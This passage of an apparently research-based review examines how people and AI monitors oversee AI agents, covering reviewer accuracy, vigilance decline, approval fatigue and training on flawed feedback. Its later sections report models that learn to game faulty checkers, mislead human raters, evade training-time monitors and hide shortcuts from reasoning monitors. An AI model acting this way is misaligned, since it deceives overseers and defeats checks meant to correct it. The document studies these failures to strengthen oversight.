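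The models did worse on the material most like ordinary agent work. Four of the strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and another collection of tool-using runs than on the other sources, and their hit rates were 25 to 28 points lower. The sources differ in several ways, so length may not be the reason. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of their 572 MALT runs. The same limit would have excluded every coding run that Deshpande and colleagues' annotators read.

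*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports better results on code generation. Its detectors, several of which use a model's internal activity instead of its text, caught 68% to 98% of shortcuts at a false alarm rate of 1%. If 1% of runs contained shortcuts, 41% to 50% of the detectors' flags would be right. The labels seem sound, since an outside annotator who had not seen them used written guidelines to label 305 of the runs and disagreed on only nine, mostly about whether certain edits counted as shortcuts.

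### Cheating or honest failure

An agent can score higher than its work deserves because it cheated or because it made ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes are far more common, so an AI reviewer that can't tell the two apart will produce many false alarms. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small record-keeping task in which replaying a run showed what had happened. Of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempt to cheat in one of two known ways and 35 were honest failures.

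| AI reviewer or check | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first set of instructions | 13 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second set of instructions | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 3.7 |

(The d′ values follow from the counts, with 0 entered as 0.5 and 14 as 13.5.)

Rewriting the small model's instructions mostly changed how readily it flagged cases. The more capable model was better at telling cheating from failure, but the test had only 14 cases of cheating, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The fixed rules did best because they described exactly the two kinds of cheating in the test. A company that knows what a fault looks like should probably write a rule for it.

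An AI reviewer is more valuable for faults that no rule covers, but the results for these faults were poor. Kezendirane scripted 30 runs with a kind of cheating that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. Gemini flagged none of them, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. The small model flagged them all when it had the full record, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A person who checked such an explanation against the record would find it false and might dismiss a correct flag.

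### When AI reviewers agree with each other

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had two AI models judge whether agents had exploited them. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.87). A third model, from a company whose models were not among the agents, agreed with them about as often. Neither original judge was significantly more lenient towards agents from its own model family.

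These judges saw how each solution performed on hidden data, where a solution that depends on the shortcut does much worse. A reviewer at work would rarely have this evidence. The judges agreed much less on a task whose data contained no real pattern to find. One judge found reward hacking in 11.7% of those runs and the other in 21.0%, with a kappa of 0.52. As with people, even close agreement would not show that the judges were right. Cheating was also very common in the test as a whole, at 57% of all judgments, so an AI reviewer's flags would be right far more often there than in daily use.

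### Pointing to the right step

A flag saves more time if it shows the person exactly where the fault is. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on this with HackBench, a collection of 169 runs in which agents carried out machine learning research. Every run contains reward hacking, which occurred naturally in 41 runs and which the researchers had a model insert in the other 128. The reviewer has to name the commands involved in the hack. The median run has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack.

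Claude Opus 5 did best at identifying the commands that were part of a hack. On average, 70% of the commands it named were correct, and it found 73% of the commands involved in hacks. Muse Wonder was correct on 68% of the commands it named and found 65% of those involved. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of the commands it named were correct. These results are respectable, since people also often disagree about which step is faulty. However, a person who opened only the named commands would sometimes see nothing wrong and clear a run that contained a hack.

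Every run in HackBench has a fault, so it can't show how often these models would report one where there was none. The natural hacks may also be easier to find than most, because people checked only the candidates that GPT-5.6 Sol selected, and the collection leaves out any hacks it missed.

In an experiment in *RH-Detect*, a model that read whole transcripts had an AUC of 0.977. Its AUC was still 0.958 when it first picked out the suspicious passages and judged only those, but fell to 0.879 when a weaker model picked them. A person who reads only the passages an AI reviewer has chosen is likewise limited by how well it chose them.

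### Longer records

AI reviewers miss more in longer transcripts. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. At those rates, an AI reviewer that missed 2% of such actions in short transcripts would miss 4% to 60% in long ones. Tests on short transcripts are little help in predicting where in that range a reviewer would fall.

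Reviewers who stop reading a run early can miss reward hacking, which typically began about 71% of the way through a run in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). Some researchers avoid the problem by excluding long runs. Wang and colleagues dropped runs of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". The median HackBench run is about five times that length.

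Another option is to divide the record. When Li and colleagues searched for natural hacks, they split each transcript into eight parts because this had found the most hacks in a pilot study. However, each part adds a chance of a false alarm. If the AI reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of fault-free parts, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 8% of fault-free runs. It could also miss faults that depend on another part, such as the airline agent's offer to upgrade one flight, which was wrong only because of a rule given at the start.

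### How much reading is left for people

At the company with 1,000 runs a day, the AI reviewer in the first example would flag about 59. Checking them at 30 to 40 minutes each would take four or five people. Reading 30 unflagged runs a day as well would bring the total to six or seven people, compared with 63 to 83 for reading everything. About five-sixths of the time spent on flags would go on false alarms, though these may take less time to check when the AI reviewer names a specific step.

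Two AI reviewers with the same accuracy can leave people very different amounts of work, depending on whether they are less confident when they are wrong. Suppose each judges 1,000 runs and gets 900 right, and a company wants 980 correct verdicts. People then have to correct 80 of the 100 mistakes. Assuming people always judge correctly, they need to read only 200 runs if 80 of one reviewer's mistakes are among the 200 verdicts it was least sure of, but 800 runs if the other's mistakes are spread evenly over all levels of confidence. A company choosing between the two should therefore measure both their accuracy and how many runs people must read to reach its target.

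Sometimes people can read only a small part of the record, however the AI reviewer ranks it. METR (2026) investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a large group of AI agents, and used about $400,000 in API credits. According to Hall and Thompson, the attacking agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR warned that the AI agents it used for the analysis were often unreliable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. An AI reviewer that does this might not flag an agent that is waiting for a reply to a message it sent to the wrong person.

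## How attention and confidence change over many reviews

An AI reviewer can reduce the number of runs that people read, but someone still has to read the flagged ones, one after another. A developer who works with an agent all day may check its output dozens of times. People might do worse at the fiftieth review than at the fifth, particularly if almost everything they have checked was fine.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

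In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, one that the check didn't catch. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

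They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| | Round 1, of 36 | Round 2, of 35 | Total, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
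| Resolved it after these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Resolved it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

In most of the failures, people did check the work, but they checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

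Python beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People were usually confident when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for resolved defects, and seeing their first-round results did not make participants' confidence more accurate. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in the test of a new interface for agent runs, where people became more confident in their judgments when they missed errors.

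People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But these ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's reviews with each other, since someone who always answers 5 isn't necessarily more careful than someone who always answers 3. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

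### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9%). One possible explanation is that a failure makes people alert and a single success makes them careless again.

The 9% comes from only six people, and fading alertness doesn't explain it well. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure's effect had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen far below it. The counts are slightly inconsistent too. The paper reports that participants resolved 40% of all silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

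People improved over the session, resolving 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. By then they had more practice and had seen which of their earlier solutions were wrong. One participant said the results made them think there might be a trap in the questions, and people using agents at work rarely get such a clear warning.

### Long watches and rare faults

Psychologists have studied falling attention since the 1940s. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe how Norman Mackworth had people watch or listen for occasional brief signals and found that they missed more of them after the first half hour. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed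 the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer targets over time. Some find that sensitivity (d′) falls, and others that only the criterion for reporting a target becomes stricter. People may also stop paying attention for part of the time, which would lower both hits and false alarms and be hard to distinguish from a combination of the other two causes.

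The decline may be smaller when people review AI outputs at their own pace. Unlike Mackworth's signals, which disappeared, an agent's log stays on the screen, so a reviewer who notices their mind has wandered can go back and reread it.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. They may stop searching sooner because they seldom find anything, or they may need stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind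 wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded that mind wandering causes most of these misses.

Reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so tests with many seeded faults overstate how well they perform in daily work. Recalculating for the base rate doesn't correct this, because the calculation assumes that the reviewer's hit rate stays the same. If a reviewer missed 10% of faults when half the outputs were faulty, a fourfold rise in the miss rate would mean missing 40% when only 1% were faulty, so the hit rate would fall from 90% to 60%.

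Using an AI reviewer to select runs should reduce this problem. In the earlier example, 1% of all runs were faulty but about 17% of the flagged ones were, so the person would see faults much more often. The problem would remain for the random sample of unflagged runs, where faults are rarest.

### Automation bias and lost practice

The rare-target effect occurs even without any machine output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, as when a wrong computer reading leads doctors to misread a heart trace.

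Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since urging Mackworth's observers to pay attention did not help them.

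Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work that kept operators in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases, so they become less prepared to handle a failure as the system improves.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents have the same effect and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent produces more text than they can follow, so they rely on quick signs of quality such as fluent writing or passed tests. Repeated approval requests tire them, and because the agent does the work, they gradually lose the skills they need to judge its output. Mitchell and colleagues blame developers for designing agents around speed and task completion while leaving users to catch the mistakes.

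The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-report or comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. In the silent-defect study, people with better Python skills caught more defects, so a programmer whose skills declined would probably catch fewer. Frequent users of agents did no worse than others, but the study compared different people in one session, so it can't show how years of use affect one person.

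One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That makes the job harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Participants in the silent-defect study improved between rounds, which suggests that people can learn some of it.

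### The right number from the wrong method

Passi and Ranjit Singh make a related argument in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed.

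The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with another set of flies.

The researcher also described an error that is hard to see even on a graph. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

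Detailed instructions might prevent such errors, but then the user has to do much of the thinking. The team's supervisor worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a short one, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Their cases show how a fault can escape a reasonable check, but Passi and Singh did not measure whether the researchers became less careful over time. The laboratory experiments on rare targets are better evidence for such a decline.

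### Approving almost everything

Many agents ask permission before taking an action that could do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for how people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

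A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request partway through a coding session to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Testers who got through that many requests may have differed from the rest, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

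The 17% is perhaps more worrying than the drop, because most testers approved the command even near the start. But they were not working on their own projects and may have felt that nothing was at stake.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their judgment would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results when it made the check the default, so it had a stake in them. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, the check missed 17%.

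Some users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report similar habits among users of OpenAI's coding agent. They add that some users approve commands they don't fully understand, because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

### When skipping a check makes sense

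Leaving an output unchecked is sometimes reasonable. One participant in the silent-defect study said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't justify much effort. Suppose one output in 20 is faulty, and five extra minutes of checking per output would catch half of the faults. Checking 20 outputs would take 100 minutes. If a missed fault takes 20 minutes to repair later, the checking saves only 10 minutes of repairs on average, so it isn't worth doing. If a missed fault destroys a week's work, checking is worthwhile because it saves 20 hours on average.

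Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that users need to be able to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic suggests that these users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch. For example, in 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

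Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would contain about four, and a user could reasonably concentrate on those, but recognising them in time is difficult. The agent that deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment was trying to free disk space, which sounds like a low-stakes task.

### Testing the remedies

Seeded errors are the best-tested remedy, although the tests used simple images. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 32 students to search crowded displays for either of two rare shapes. Adding 50 displays with known targets to 150 ordinary ones raised the share of targets they found in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%, without significantly changing false alarms. After each added display, the students saw where the target had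 been. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from this feedback alone.

The benefit depended on the seeded targets resembling the real ones. When every seeded target was the same shape, people got no better at finding targets of the other shape. A company that plants only dangerous commands in its agents' logs should not expect reviewers to get better at noticing misread dates.

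Using simulated images, Chen and Howe compared seeding with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram. With seeding, one reader saw each test image, along with about seven seeded images for every ten test images, so the workload was the same as with two readers. Seeding produced more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in d′. People may have become more willing to report a target, which can still be worthwhile where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

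Seeding long agent runs takes a lot of reviewers' time. At Becker and colleagues' ratio of one seeded item to three ordinary ones, a company whose staff read 59 flagged runs a day would need to add about 20 seeded runs, which would take 10 to 13 hours to read. Seeding permission requests would add little work because each takes only seconds to read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the seeded items a reviewer misses to decide when that reviewer needs a break or more training.

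Asking for fewer approvals reduces the burden on the user. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. With an AI reviewer judging those requests, the agent stopped to ask the user only three times. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports whether people judge the remaining requests more carefully. The research on rare targets suggests they might, if a larger share of those requests is dangerous.

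Prompts that ask users to think first are harder to assess. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having users record their own view before they see the agent's, or asking them what evidence would change their mind. The silent-defect study suggests a more specific question, such as which input would make the code fail, but it did not test such a prompt. Forcing people to wait did not eliminate the rare-target effect in experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, and neither did showing them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

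Breaks have older and more direct support. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers between tasks, but they did not test this on people who review agents. A reviewer who takes over mid-run may not know about a rule given at the start that makes a later step wrong. Changing reviewers between runs avoids this, although reading one run can take 30 to 40 minutes, about as long as Mackworth's observers took to start missing more signals.

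## Training models on judgments that are costly or wrong

A reviewer's mistake about one output usually affects only that output, but when developers train a model on thousands of reviewers' judgments, the mistakes can affect everything the model produces afterwards.

People often compare two outputs and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores outputs much as the model of Novartis chemists' preferences scored molecules. The main model then produces many outputs, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Where an automatic check exists, such as a test for a computer program, the result can serve as the score.

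### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose careful raters would prefer output A to output B with probability p, but each rater flips their answer by mistake with probability e. A recorded choice of A comes either from someone who preferred A and made no mistake or from someone who preferred B and did:

recorded preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.3, the recorded preference is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.66. Most recorded choices still favour A, as they would for any e below 0.5, but developers need more choices to get the same reliability. A single careful rater would choose A 90% of the time, and matching that would take a majority vote of 15 error-prone raters.

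This assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose that B is wrong but plausible, and that each rater prefers it 60% of the time. A majority of 15 raters then chooses B 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 chooses it 98% of the time. More data only reinforce the wrong preference in the model, because the raters share the mistake.

Developers can sometimes turn an error that raters share into a random one. People who compared chatbot replies, whether spoken or written, tended to favour the second one. Shuffling the order keeps this bias from consistently favouring any particular reply. But shuffling doesn't help with a plausible falsehood, because the order doesn't affect how plausible it is.

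### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Errors in a model's reward also change the model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using automatic checkers with deliberate faults.

| What the checker did wrong | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flipped some verdicts at random | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
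| Rejected correct answers in one format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Fell to nearly zero |

The model could avoid wrongful rejection by dropping the format that triggered it, but training gave it no incentive to avoid wrongful acceptance. With the "python" fault, it learned to write code that was never run and then make up the result. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

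The random errors did little lasting harm because nothing the model wrote could make them more likely. Egashira and colleagues cite an earlier study in which flipping up to 40% of verdicts reduced performance only slightly, though another found a larger effect. They also cite a theoretical analysis that uses the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. With random errors, the model can learn perfectly if this difference is positive, and training collapses if it is negative. For a checker that flips verdicts at rate e, the difference is 1 − 2e, the same factor as in the formula for raters.

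When the checker's errors were systematic, accuracy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. When the checker accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50. A reviewer's hit rate on current outputs may therefore be a poor predictor of their hit rate after a model has trained on their judgments.

### Training on what people approve

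In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
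| Answers, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were correct only slightly more often. People put in at least as much effort as before, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. During training, programs were rewarded for passing two very simple tests, which was close to how the students judging them checked code. After training, wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, and they tended to be harder to read.

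Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. The software also cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model being trained could not have worked out the answer.

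Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept the newer model but brought back the cuts and again left out passages. Accuracy hardly improved, but it did not fall as it had in the original setup, so the choice of model may matter too. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human judges. They say that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

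The criticism is convincing, and the 2024 experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But its human judges did accept more wrong answers, and the experiment's flaws suggest when to expect this. If whoever supplies the reward can't check the answer, a model can improve its score only by sounding right. People often can't check when they judge a newly proposed molecule from a drawing, or an agent's run from its closing message.

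### Where to spend a few good checks

Developers may have a reliable check but lack the resources to run it on every output. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a limited number of such checks during training. Their models solved programming and arithmetic puzzles and could cheat, for example by replacing the function that ran the tests. A check that used few resources accepted these cheats, while a stronger one caught them.

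In the programming task, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem. The training software compared each answer's reward with the average for its group, then divided the difference by the group's standard deviation. If k of K answers pass the cheap check and the rest all fail with the same reward, each passing answer gets a push of:

push = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

In a group of 16 answers, the push toward each passing answer is 3.75 if only one passes and 0.56 if twelve do. An answer that passes by cheating therefore influences the model most when almost no others in its group pass. Li and colleagues applied their strong checks first to the groups with the fewest passes.

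The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. A program earned 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for failing. Suppose four of the 16 programs in a group cheat, the rest fail, and the strong check catches all four cheats. If the cheats receive 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues gave them −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it, so the model learns to avoid the cheat instead of repeating it.

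At the start, about 24% of the answers were cheats. With strong checks on a third of the passing answers, the method almost eliminated cheating within about ten training steps. When the researchers kept the same penalty and budget rule but chose groups at random, 36% to 52% of answers near the end of training were cheats, compared with 53% without any strong checks. The targeted method also needed only about half as many checks, because fewer answers passed once cheating had stopped. Checking 20% of passing answers was also enough, but checking 10% was not.

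Random variation did lasting harm in the arithmetic task. One alternative method checked answers at random and enlarged each penalty to make up for missed cheating. This gave the right correction on average and suppressed cheating, but its models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with the targeted method.

The models were small, training lasted only 40 steps, and the strong check was a program that the researchers assumed to be reliable. A human reviewer would be slower and less reliable. One arithmetic run had a budget of 1,498 strong checks. If each check meant spending 30 minutes reading an agent's trajectory, the checks would take about 750 hours. Li and colleagues also warn that if the strong check has blind spots, training will push the model towards them.

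### Accurate before training, fooled during it

Another option is to have an AI reviewer look for cheating throughout training and to penalise what it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared real AI reviewers with artificial ones, which gave the correct verdict except for some flipped at random. The artificial reviewers with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real reviewers whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

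The rewards in their programming task help explain this. A program received 3.5 if it passed and 0.5 if it only compiled, and a flag from the reviewer subtracted 3. With a 90% accurate reviewer whose errors were random, a cheat received 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and was wrongly flagged 10% of the time, so it averaged more than a cheat, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25. But if the model finds a kind of cheat that the reviewer always misses, that cheat receives the full 3.5.

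The models did find such weaknesses. When they trained against an AI reviewer, 29% of their cheating programs came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% when they trained without one. These explanations were only very weakly associated with the reviewer's mistakes, so they probably account for little of the evasion. In the runs that Wong and colleagues examined most closely, the reviewer's accuracy fell by 43% during training. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three other AI reviewers not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so keeping a second AI reviewer out of training is only partial protection.

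Among AI reviewers that had scored about equally before training, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. Easier training problems also helped, because the model could earn more reward by solving them honestly. In another task, a model had learned to invent facts to make biographies more detailed, and a more capable reviewer with a lower threshold for flagging eliminated the problem. The experiments used one small model and known ways of cheating, so the remedies may work less well on cheats that nobody has anticipated.

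### When the penalty reaches the written reasoning

Reviewers often rely on an agent's written reasoning to see why it did something. If training penalises a model for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward could produce better-behaved agents when the training pressure was light. Wong and colleagues cite the same research to warn that such penalties can fail to stop cheating and lead to reasoning that conceals it.

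Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), which Google published in October, describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

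In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, although it comes from only two runs.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, an increase in line with the signs in its solutions. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

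Readers of agent trajectories should therefore treat an admission of cheating as useful evidence, but should not take its absence as reassurance. They also need to know whether the developer penalised the content of the reasoning during training. If a new version of an agent admits to fewer shortcuts, a reviewer has to check what it did in a sample of runs, such as which files it changed, to find out whether it takes fewer. Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalties on outputs alone can also make reasoning less open, so leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not be enough.

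### Speech, signals and molecules

All of these training experiments used text or code, so they don't show how large the effects would be for audio, time series or molecules, but the same kinds of error could arise. Listeners readily notice loudness, so a speech model trained on their choices might learn to produce louder speech instead of clearer speech. A molecule generator trained on chemists' preferences might learn to avoid phenols, even when one would make a good drug.

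Good checks are also harder to get for these outputs. A program's full set of tests runs quickly, but a chemist may need months to make and test a molecule, and confirming a blocked artery takes an X-ray examination. A direct test could follow Wen and colleagues' design, with people judging outputs from before and after training. This test would need outputs whose quality laboratory tests or medical examinations had already established, and a reward model with access to the information needed to judge them.
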